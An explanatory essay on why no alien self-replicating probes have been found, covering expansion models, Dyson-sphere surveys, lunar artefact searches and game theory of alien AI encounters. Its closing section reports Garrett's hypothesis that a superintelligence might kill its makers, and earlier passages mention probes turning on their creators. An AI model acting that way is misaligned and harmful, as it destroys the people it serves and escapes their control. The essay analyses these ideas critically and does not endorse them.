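Sagan and Newman also suggested that some civilizations might build machines to hunt self-replicating probes. In a related proposal, some of the probes mutate and prey on the rest. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) argues that the mutants would struggle to catch their prey because both have the same top speed. Duncan Forgan examined the idea in more detail in 2019 and, according to Kipping's summary, found that predators generally do not reduce the probe population by much. Predators that had cleared the whole Galaxy would also have spread through it themselves, so we would still need to explain why nobody has found them.

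Copying errors would affect every civilization's probes, whatever its motives. In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) argues that because no component is perfectly accurate, errors can build up over generations until the probes break down. Kowald concludes that with finite resources and finite lifespans, the optimal design always ends in this "error catastrophe". Many civilizations could then exist, each with a small sphere of probes around it.

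The stored instructions are fairly easy to protect. Suppose they take up 10¹² bits, or 125 gigabytes, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. The probe keeps five copies and uses the majority value for each bit. An error gets through only if at least three copies are wrong at the same place. The probability of this is about 10⁻¹⁷ per bit and 10⁻⁵ for the whole set. Over the 10,000 generations needed to cross the Galaxy, the chance of at least one wrong bit is about 10%, provided the flips are independent.

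Machinery is harder to protect, because worn tools make worse tools and the instruments that test the parts are also copies. But the expansion can continue despite many failures. If each probe builds four copies, more than one in four must work on average, and the defective ones must not use up all the resources. Living things also have imprecise parts, finite resources and finite lifespans, yet they have reproduced for billions of years, though they have also changed a great deal, as Sagan and Newman feared probes would. Kowald's conclusion therefore depends heavily on what the design is optimal for. Makers who wanted their probes to continue for 10,000 generations could devote more resources to accuracy.

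Another possibility is that the Sun lies in a gap. Geoffrey Landis proposed in 1998 that if some settlements start new ones and others don't, lines of settlement can die out and leave large regions empty. In 2019 Jonathan Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues added the motions of the stars to such a model, in which gaps form partly because some planets are more habitable than others. Kipping replies that habitability probably matters much less to machines. Tipler expected probes to find raw material in any system with asteroids or comets. In Ellery's *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), probes follow stars rich enough in heavy elements, so there might still be gaps around the stars with the least of them, but the Sun, which has rocky planets and metallic asteroids, isn't one of those stars.

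### Would visiting every star be worth it?

Corbet proposes that civilizations get bored and give up exploring after meeting enough others at the same level. In this account, technology levels off not far above humanity's, and the Galaxy has a modest number of civilizations, very roughly 100,000. Their probes could send home only knowledge, and a thousandth red dwarf would add little to it. The makers would also have to worry that a vast number of intelligent machines might turn on them.

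Boredom is a poor explanation if civilizations meet through probes. If every civilization's probes kept going until they had met ten others, each civilization would on average receive probes from ten others, and the solar system should have been visited too. Corbet's account therefore works better if civilizations discover each other by radio before they launch anything, which Corbet allows for. Diminishing returns are also a weak reason to stop a self-replicating probe, since further visits require nothing more from its makers.

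The remaining consideration is fear, which Ellery uses as an argument for launching. A civilization that suspects its neighbours are hostile needs to know where they are and what they are doing, and self-replicating probes are the most efficient way to find out. Corbet concedes that the "weakest link" may be the requirement that civilizations be dense enough to halt exploration, or that none of them want such probes. With 100,000 civilizations, each one's chance of launching would have to be below about 1 in 33,000 for there to be even a 5% chance that none did.

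### One launch per million galaxies

Probes that can cross the Galaxy might also cross to others. Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, published a deliberately simple model of this in June 2026. It has three parameters: the rate λ at which each galaxy launches an expansion, the speed u at which the expansion travels, and the earliest time at which launches can happen. Each launch sends out a sphere that never stops growing, and any galaxy it reaches becomes "infected", which in the model means that no new observers arise there. The infected fraction is

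f = 1 − exp(−X)

where X is the expected number of launches early enough and near enough to have reached a given galaxy. This is the exp(−Np) rule again, with launches in other galaxies included.

For the earliest launch, Kipping uses two dates. The oldest known small rocky planets formed when the universe was about 2.8 billion years old, and Earth took another 4.5 billion years to produce a technological species, which makes 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. The other date, 4.5 billion years, allows for rocky planets from very early on, and Kipping considers it more realistic. These are the launch rates that would have filled half the universe by today:

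| Speed of expansion | Earliest launch after the Big Bang | Galaxies that have ever launched |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 1 in 240,000 |
| A tenth of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 in 1 million |
| Close to light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 in 1 billion |

One launch per million galaxies is about one per 10¹⁷ stars. Ten times as many launches would raise the share of space filled by probes from half to 99.9%.

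A simpler formula, which Kipping derives for a universe that doesn't expand, gives a check on the middle row:

X = (π/3) n λ u³ T⁴

The number of galaxies per unit volume is n, which Kipping takes as 0.01 per cubic megaparsec (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light years). T is the time since launches became possible, 9.3 billion years. A tenth of light speed is about 31 megaparsecs per billion years. Half the galaxies are filled when X is ln 2, or 0.69, so λ is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ launches per galaxy per billion years. Kipping's full calculation, which includes the expansion of the universe, gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁷.

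The two estimates agree to within a factor of three. They differ because the static formula uses today's spacing between galaxies throughout, but galaxies used to be closer together, so early launches reached more of them. In a static universe, an expansion that began 9.3 billion years ago at a tenth of light speed would now fill a sphere containing about a million galaxies, which is consistent with the one-in-a-million figure.

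This limit is far stricter than the one for the Milky Way alone, but it still applies only to the number of civilizations multiplied by each one's chance of launching. If every galaxy had Corbet's 100,000 civilizations, the chance of any one launching would have to be about one in 10¹¹. The limit also covers only expansions that cross between galaxies and never stop.

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's 2013 paper considered the energy needed for intergalactic spread, which Kipping leaves out. Hein and Baxter estimate that a probe with a human-level computer would have a payload of 260 tonnes. By Hart's figures, the fuel to bring that payload to a tenth of light speed and stop it again holds roughly 1.5 × 10²¹ joules. Humanity, at about 20 terawatts, uses that much in a little over two years. The Sun emits enough energy in about four seconds for a million such probes, one for each galaxy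 in that sphere. Energy would be a serious obstacle for a civilization like today's, but hardly for one that could capture most of its star's light. Keeping a probe working for the tens of millions of years between galaxies may be harder.

### Observers in the unfilled part

Kipping points out that Earth's location in an unfilled region does not by itself show that launches are rarer than this. In the model, observers can arise only in regions that no expansion has reached, so they will all see an unfilled region around them even if 99.9% of the universe is full. The conclusion they may draw depends on which of two principles they use to reason from their own existence.

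Under the self-sampling assumption, observers reason as if they were randomly drawn from all observers who actually exist. All of these observers live in unfilled regions, whether the universe is nearly empty of probes or nearly full. An observer is therefore equally likely to be in an unfilled region in either case, so an observer's existence alone provides almost no evidence about the launch rate.

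Under the self-indication assumption, a hypothesis gains weight in proportion to the number of observers it predicts. Kipping supposes that civilizations arise in proportion to launches, so that their number depends on the launch rate times the unfilled share:

number of observers ∝ λ exp(−kλ)

where k collects everything that doesn't depend on λ. A very low rate means few civilizations, and a very high one leaves them nowhere to live. The maximum is at kλ = 1, when 63% of the universe is full. So on this assumption observers should expect expansions to be common enough to have filled a large part of the universe.

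Kipping goes further and finds tacit support for the expansions here. Without them, the self-indication assumption favours a universe crowded with civilizations. That seems to conflict with our failure to detect any, so something must be reducing the number of observers. Kipping acknowledges that expansions are only one possible explanation. The conflict could equally be a reason to doubt the self-indication assumption, and philosophers have not settled whether that assumption or a rival is right.

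Observers may also have evidence beyond their own existence. If filling a galaxy with probes changed its appearance, and the probes spread at a tenth of light speed, people in an unfilled region could see filled galaxies long before the probes arrived, because the light would reach them first. If the probes spread at close to light speed, people would have little warning.

The difficulty arises only for probes that prevent observers from evolving. A probe that surveyed the solar system and settled in the asteroid belt would not stop people from evolving and looking for it. If a thorough search found no such probe, that would be evidence that none came.

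## Machine civilizations: arguments about their nature and searches for them

Any self-replicating probe in the asteroid belt would be a machine, and its builders might well be machines too, as the historian of science Steven Dick argued in 2003. Hein and Baxter cite this work when they warn that an Ambassador, their probe for making contact, might meet an alien AI. According to Ellery's summary of Dick's "Intelligence Principle", a technical culture keeps evolving in ways that increase its knowledge, which may lead from biological to machine intelligence if the species lasts long enough.

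The argument depends mostly on age. Ellery cites an estimate that other civilizations, if there are any, have a median age of 1.7 billion years. If AI arrives 200 years after radio, a civilization that lasts just a million years spends 0.02% of that time with radio but without AI, so anyone who detects it at a random moment will almost certainly find AI there.

However, a civilization could keep its AI as a tool without putting it in charge, and the idea that every culture pursues knowledge is a generalisation from one planet. The conclusion that an old civilization would have advanced AI is therefore safer than the conclusion that it would consist of AI.

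Hein and Baxter also cite Robert Bradbury's "Matrioshka brain", a vast number of spacecraft that orbit a star in layers and use its light to run AIs. It is named after Russian nesting dolls because each layer can run on the heat that the layer inside it gives off. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which would run about 4 × 10¹⁸ computers as powerful as a human brain if each used the 100 megawatts that Hein and Baxter allow.

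Bradbury and Milan Ćirković later suggested that machine civilizations would prefer the cold outer parts of the Galaxy, since computing takes less energy at low temperatures. Ellery replies that a machine can radiate its heat into deep space from anywhere.

### Would a meeting have to be a contest?

Hein and Baxter describe an encounter with an extraterrestrial intelligence (ETI) as a game in which each side has a reward function, a rule that scores every outcome. They call a game cooperative if the functions are the same and competitive if they differ. There are so many possible functions that a probe and an ETI would almost certainly have different ones, so they conclude that a meeting between one probe and one ETI is "necessarily competitive".

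This follows only from their definition. In standard game theory, a two-player game is fully competitive when whatever one player gains, the other loses. Rewards that merely differ leave room for both to do well. Suppose an Ambassador wants to photograph a planet and an alien machine wants metal from the asteroids. The first number in each cell is the Ambassador's reward and the second is the alien's:

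| | Alien leaves the probe alone | Alien attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ambassador keeps off the asteroids | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.7 |
| Ambassador interferes with the mining | 0.6, 0.5 | 0, 0.4 |

The two have different reward functions, yet each earns the most reward by leaving the other alone, whatever the other does. Similar goals do not prevent conflict, since two identical mining machines will clash if each is built to take the same asteroid for itself. Hein and Baxter themselves list general-sum and coordination games, in which both sides can gain, among the forms an encounter might take.

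In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual peace to mutual war. Ellery notes that civilizations that meet only once and know nothing about each other would be driven to strike first. Repeated encounters can change this. A player using tit-for-tat begins by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. The usual textbook payoffs are 5 for attacking a peaceful opponent, 3 each for peace, 1 each for war and 0 for the victim of a one-sided attack. With these payoffs, if both sides play tit-for-tat, neither can gain by switching strategies as long as the chance of another round is at least two-thirds.

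Ellery calls tit-for-tat optimal, but the best strategy depends on the opponent. Tit-for-tat also fails if the first attack destroys the victim, since nobody is left to retaliate. The danger of a meeting therefore depends on what each side wants and how much damage a surprise attack could do.

### Proving an alien program safe

Hein and Baxter's other formal argument is about an Ambassador with the complete code of an alien AI, perhaps received as a radio signal. They argue that the Ambassador could not prove the program safe, because a checker must be at least as powerful as the program it checks. They cite Löb's theorem as proof: if a formal system can prove "if X is provable, then X", it can already prove X.

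Hein and Baxter take X to be "alien program is safe". If the Ambassador could prove that a proof of X would make X true, then by Löb's theorem it could prove X itself. Hein and Baxter say that this contradicts the Ambassador's weaker powers of deduction. But the theorem does not compare the power of different programs, so at this step they assume what they set out to show, that a weaker program cannot prove X.

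Löb's theorem does matter for a different problem, which Hein and Baxter mention as the source of their argument. To trust a successor it is designing, an AI would need a proof in advance that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same formal system, the AI cannot prove this in general, because by Löb's theorem it could then prove every statement, including false ones. An Ambassador with alien code in its memory does not need such a general proof, only one about a single program.

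Simple checkers can supply proofs of that kind. Nobody can predict the moves of a much stronger chess program, but a short program can check that every move is legal. Similarly, a checker could confirm that an alien program has no instruction for operating the transmitter and no means of altering its own code or writing outside its allotted memory. The alien could even send a proof with the program, which would take far less ingenuity to check line by line than to find.

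Rice's theorem supports a more limited version of Hein and Baxter's claim. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. To see why, take any program P and write a new one that runs P in isolation and then, if P ever finishes, does something harmful. The new program is safe only if P runs forever. A perfect safety checker could therefore tell which programs finish, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs. (Strictly, this applies to computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, but far too many to check one by one.)

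This limit applies to every checker, however intelligent, and to simple programs as well as sophisticated ones. A checker can still succeed with many individual programs and return "don't know" for the rest. An Ambassador could run only the code it had proved safe, though it would reject some harmless programs.

That policy does not help against an alien AI that runs on its own hardware and does not share its code. A proof would also need a formal definition of "safe for humanity", which nobody has. So Hein and Baxter are right that an Ambassador would have no guarantee, though mostly for practical reasons.

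Hein and Baxter add that even if the two minds have different values, the encounter might harm neither, and empathy "could be a key to mutual understanding". By empathy they mean relating to another's emotional state, which does not require predicting everything the other will do. They give no reason to expect it in an alien machine, and one of their examples from fiction counts against this suggestion. In Arthur C. Clarke's *The Fountains of Paradise*, an alien probe called Starglider understands human culture well enough to demolish religion by argument, perhaps on purpose.

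### Waste heat

A Matrioshka brain would be hard to hide. It would have to release the energy it absorbs from starlight as heat, so the star would look dimmer in visible light and brighter in the infrared. In 1960, Freeman Dyson proposed searching for this infrared radiation. Astronomers call any structure that collects much of a star's light a Dyson sphere, whether or not it holds computers. Unlike radio searches, this method works even if a civilization has no wish to communicate.

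The early searches mostly used IRAS, a satellite that surveyed the sky in 1983 and catalogued about 250,000 infrared sources. Astronomers also used the later Infrared Space Observatory. Nearly all the searches were for complete Dyson spheres, and none produced a strong candidate.

Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, looked for partial spheres, which let some starlight through. They combined measurements from the Gaia satellite, which gives distances, with infrared data from the 2MASS survey and the WISE satellite. They then compared each star with 220,745 models of a star inside a structure that catches at least a tenth of its light and glows at 100 to 700 kelvin. The following table gives the number of stars left after each step:

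| Step | Stars left |
|---|---|
| Within about 980 light years | 5 million |
| Detected by WISE at 12 and 22 micrometres | 320,000 |
| Good match to a model | 11,243 |
| Outside dusty nebulae, as judged by a neural network | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, a close companion or other problems | 5,137 |
| Clear infrared signal | 368 |
| Inspection of the images by eye | 7 |

All seven are M dwarfs, small, cool stars. The structures around them would catch between 3% and 16% of the starlight, according to the final fits. Dust could also cause the excess heat, but discs of warm dust are very rare around M dwarfs.

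Background galaxies turned out to be a better explanation. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reports radio sources close to three of the seven stars, labelled A, B and G. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2025) then examined the source near G with two networks of radio telescopes. The source lies more than 5 arcseconds from the star and has a brightness temperature above 100 million kelvin, typical of matter around a giant black hole in a distant galaxy. The star emits no detectable radio waves. In the WISE images, the infrared light is centred on the star at short wavelengths, but its centre shifts towards the galaxy at 12 and 22 micrometres.

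WISE blurs together objects within 6 to 12 arcseconds of each other, so such coincidences are expected. Circles 6 arcseconds in radius around 5 million stars cover about 44 square degrees of sky. A type of galaxy that appears once in every six square degrees would produce about seven false alarms. The astronomer Andrew Blain estimated in 2024 that hot, dust-obscured galaxies are common enough to explain all seven.

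Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked the other six candidates and three newer ones, H, I and J. They found significant contamination for B and C, suggestive evidence of it for A, and marginal evidence for E, F, H and J. Only D and I show no obvious sign of contamination, but this isn't evidence of a Dyson sphere, because a galaxy almost exactly behind the star would cause no measurable shift.

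If D and I turn out to be ordinary stars too, large warm structures will be rare around nearby stars, but the search would have missed many kinds of structure. It discarded nearly 4,800 stars with a suitable spectrum because their infrared signal was too weak. A complete sphere would be missing from the sample, since Gaia needs visible light to measure a distance. The search would also miss a very efficient Matrioshka brain with an outermost layer at 50 kelvin, because its heat would peak near 60 micrometres, well beyond the range of WISE.

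An earlier Hephaistos study of more than 100 million stars set upper limits on how common partial Dyson spheres are. In the most favourable case, the limit was 1 in 100,000 stars, which would still allow a million in the Galaxy.

Self-replicating probes could escape searches for waste heat. A billion of Hein and Baxter's probes, at 100 megawatts each, would emit less than a billionth of the Sun's output. These searches therefore test Bradbury's picture but provide almost no evidence about whether probes have spread.

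Astronomers have also looked for the same effect in whole galaxies. As Sergey Ivliev recounts in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, a 2015 survey of WISE data found no obvious case of a galaxy with much of its starlight turned into heat. This counts against expansions that enclose most of the stars they reach. An expansion of small probes, like a fleet in the asteroid belt, would leave a galaxy looking normal.

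### Artefacts in the solar system

The Hart-Tipler argument assumes that people would have noticed a probe in the solar system. Ellery cites a 2012 analysis that found spacecraft had examined only a limited part of the solar system closely enough to detect an object 10 metres across. If a search has a 1% chance of finding a probe that is there, finding nothing lowers the odds that one is there by only 1%.

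The Moon is the best-explored place beyond Earth. The Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed it at a resolution of half a metre, and software trained to flag unusual features, rather than specific objects, picked out the Apollo 15 lander. Ellery considers the maps good enough to rule out artefacts on the surface. But small impacts churn the lunar soil and would destroy or bury most equipment within 40 to 80 million years, so the maps provide little evidence about visits before then.

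Evidence of a self-replicating probe would be harder to identify on asteroids. Wasting nothing would make sense for such a probe, and Ellery finds that the likely by-products of its chemistry, such as clays, also occur naturally. Many asteroids are loose piles of rubble, on which mining scars would be hard to recognise. Ellery mentions porcelain, which a probe might use for electrical insulators, as one clear sign.

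Ellery proposes searching the Moon for the remains of nuclear reactors. The proposal assumes that a visiting probe would build factories there, and that they would number 1.5 million after 13 generations, or six and a half years. Each would need 2 megawatts, even during the two-week lunar night. Uranium suitable for reactors is scarce on the Moon, but a reactor can turn the more plentiful thorium-232 into uranium-233 and split that. The waste would include neodymium-144 and barium-137, so an unusual ratio of thorium to either of them could reveal an old reactor. Scientists discovered a 1.8-billion-year-old natural reactor in Gabon in a similar way, because its ore had too little uranium-235.

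The factories would together use almost 4,000 tonnes of thorium a year. Ellery expects this to leave a widespread signature, but the lunar crust holds about 10¹³ tonnes of thorium, so a century of operation would consume only 1 part in 25 million. Searchers would have to find the waste itself. They would also have to allow for geology, which naturally concentrates thorium in some regions. Comparing isotopes of a single element would be a better test. Fission produces a lot of neodymium-144 but hardly any neodymium-142, and geology barely separates the two.

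Ellery also suggests that a probe would leave a gift in exchange for the material it took, perhaps a machine able to build anything, including a copy of itself. The probe might bury the gift beside metal from an asteroid impact, where only a species able to mine the Moon would find it. One candidate region is the northern rim of the South Pole-Aitken basin, where magnetic anomalies may mark buried iron.

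The case for a buried gift relies on the sense of fairness seen in monkeys, apes and people, which is weak evidence about alien machines. The search would cost little if lunar miners were digging anyway, but finding nothing would rule out a gift only where they had dug. Normal isotope ratios would rule out thorium waste only where someone had taken samples, and would not be evidence against probes that used sunlight or never landed on the Moon.

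### AI as the reason for the silence

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson gave the name Great Filter to whatever makes it so unlikely that lifeless matter will lead to a lasting, expanding civilization. The filter could be an early step, such as the origin of life, or a late one that humanity has yet to face.

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, suggests that AI is a late great filter. Garrett argues that AI advances faster than space travel, so every civilization develops superintelligence while it still lives on one planet. Rival groups may then destroy each other with AI weapons, or a superintelligence may kill its makers, for instance with an engineered virus. Garrett expects civilizations to last 100 to 200 years once they can communicate by radio. The Drake equation estimates the number of communicating civilizations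 in the Galaxy, and with this lifetime and optimistic values for its other terms, it gives only one or two at any time.

That would explain why radio astronomers hear nothing, but not why no probes have arrived. An AI that had killed its makers would still be there, and Garrett acknowledges that a post-biological civilization would be especially well suited to spread through the Galaxy. The filter can explain the absence of probes only if the AI nearly always perishes too. Garrett's optimistic values imply that a new civilization arises every 100 years, or about 100 million over 10 billion years. For there to be even a 5% chance that none of them left behind an AI that spread, each civilization's chance of doing so must be below about 1 in 30 million. Ellery similarly argues that a filter that strikes after a civilization has launched self-replicating probes cannot explain why the probes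 are absent.

If Garrett's proposal is right, radio surveys should find at most one or two civilizations in the Galaxy, and no civilization should be old. Detecting several at once, or a single ancient one, would be strong evidence against it. Continued silence would support it only weakly, because astronomers would also expect silence if life were rare. If humanity develops superintelligence and goes on to settle other worlds, the filter is not universal.

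Ivliev places the filter slightly later, at the stage when machines can mine, manufacture, repair themselves and launch probes away from their home planet with little help from living beings, which the paper calls autonomous AI-cosmoindustry. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from this stage and proposes that no old, stable civilization within reach of the Sun ever got there. Any that did would send out small probes as backups of its knowledge and perhaps its biology. At 1% of light speed, a 10 kg probe has 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, about as much energy as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre near Earth in nine hours.

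The astrophysicist Sergei Popov argued in 2026 that rational AI advisers would talk civilizations out of expanding for prestige. Ivliev replies that what is rational depends on the goal, and that backups are worth having if pV > c, where p is the chance of a catastrophe at home, V is the value of surviving it and c is the cost of the probes. The inequality leaves out the chance that a backup fails. It also omits the risk that the limits on replication fail, which should be included in c.

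Ivliev predicts that there are no galaxies full of Dyson spheres. If an expansion did reach the solar system, the signs would be small, inactive objects on the Moon, on asteroids or in stable orbits. Farther away, there might be brief, weak signals or planets with unexplained lights on their night sides. A galaxy that plainly ran on captured starlight would contradict the prediction that expansion is quiet.

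Ivliev infers from the lack of artefacts that no old civilization came this way, but the quieter the expansion Ivliev predicts, the weaker that inference is. An ancient probe on the Moon would confirm the prediction about how civilizations expand, but refute the claim that no civilization within reach had done so. It would also seriously challenge Garrett's argument, since at least one civilization would have lasted long enough to send it.
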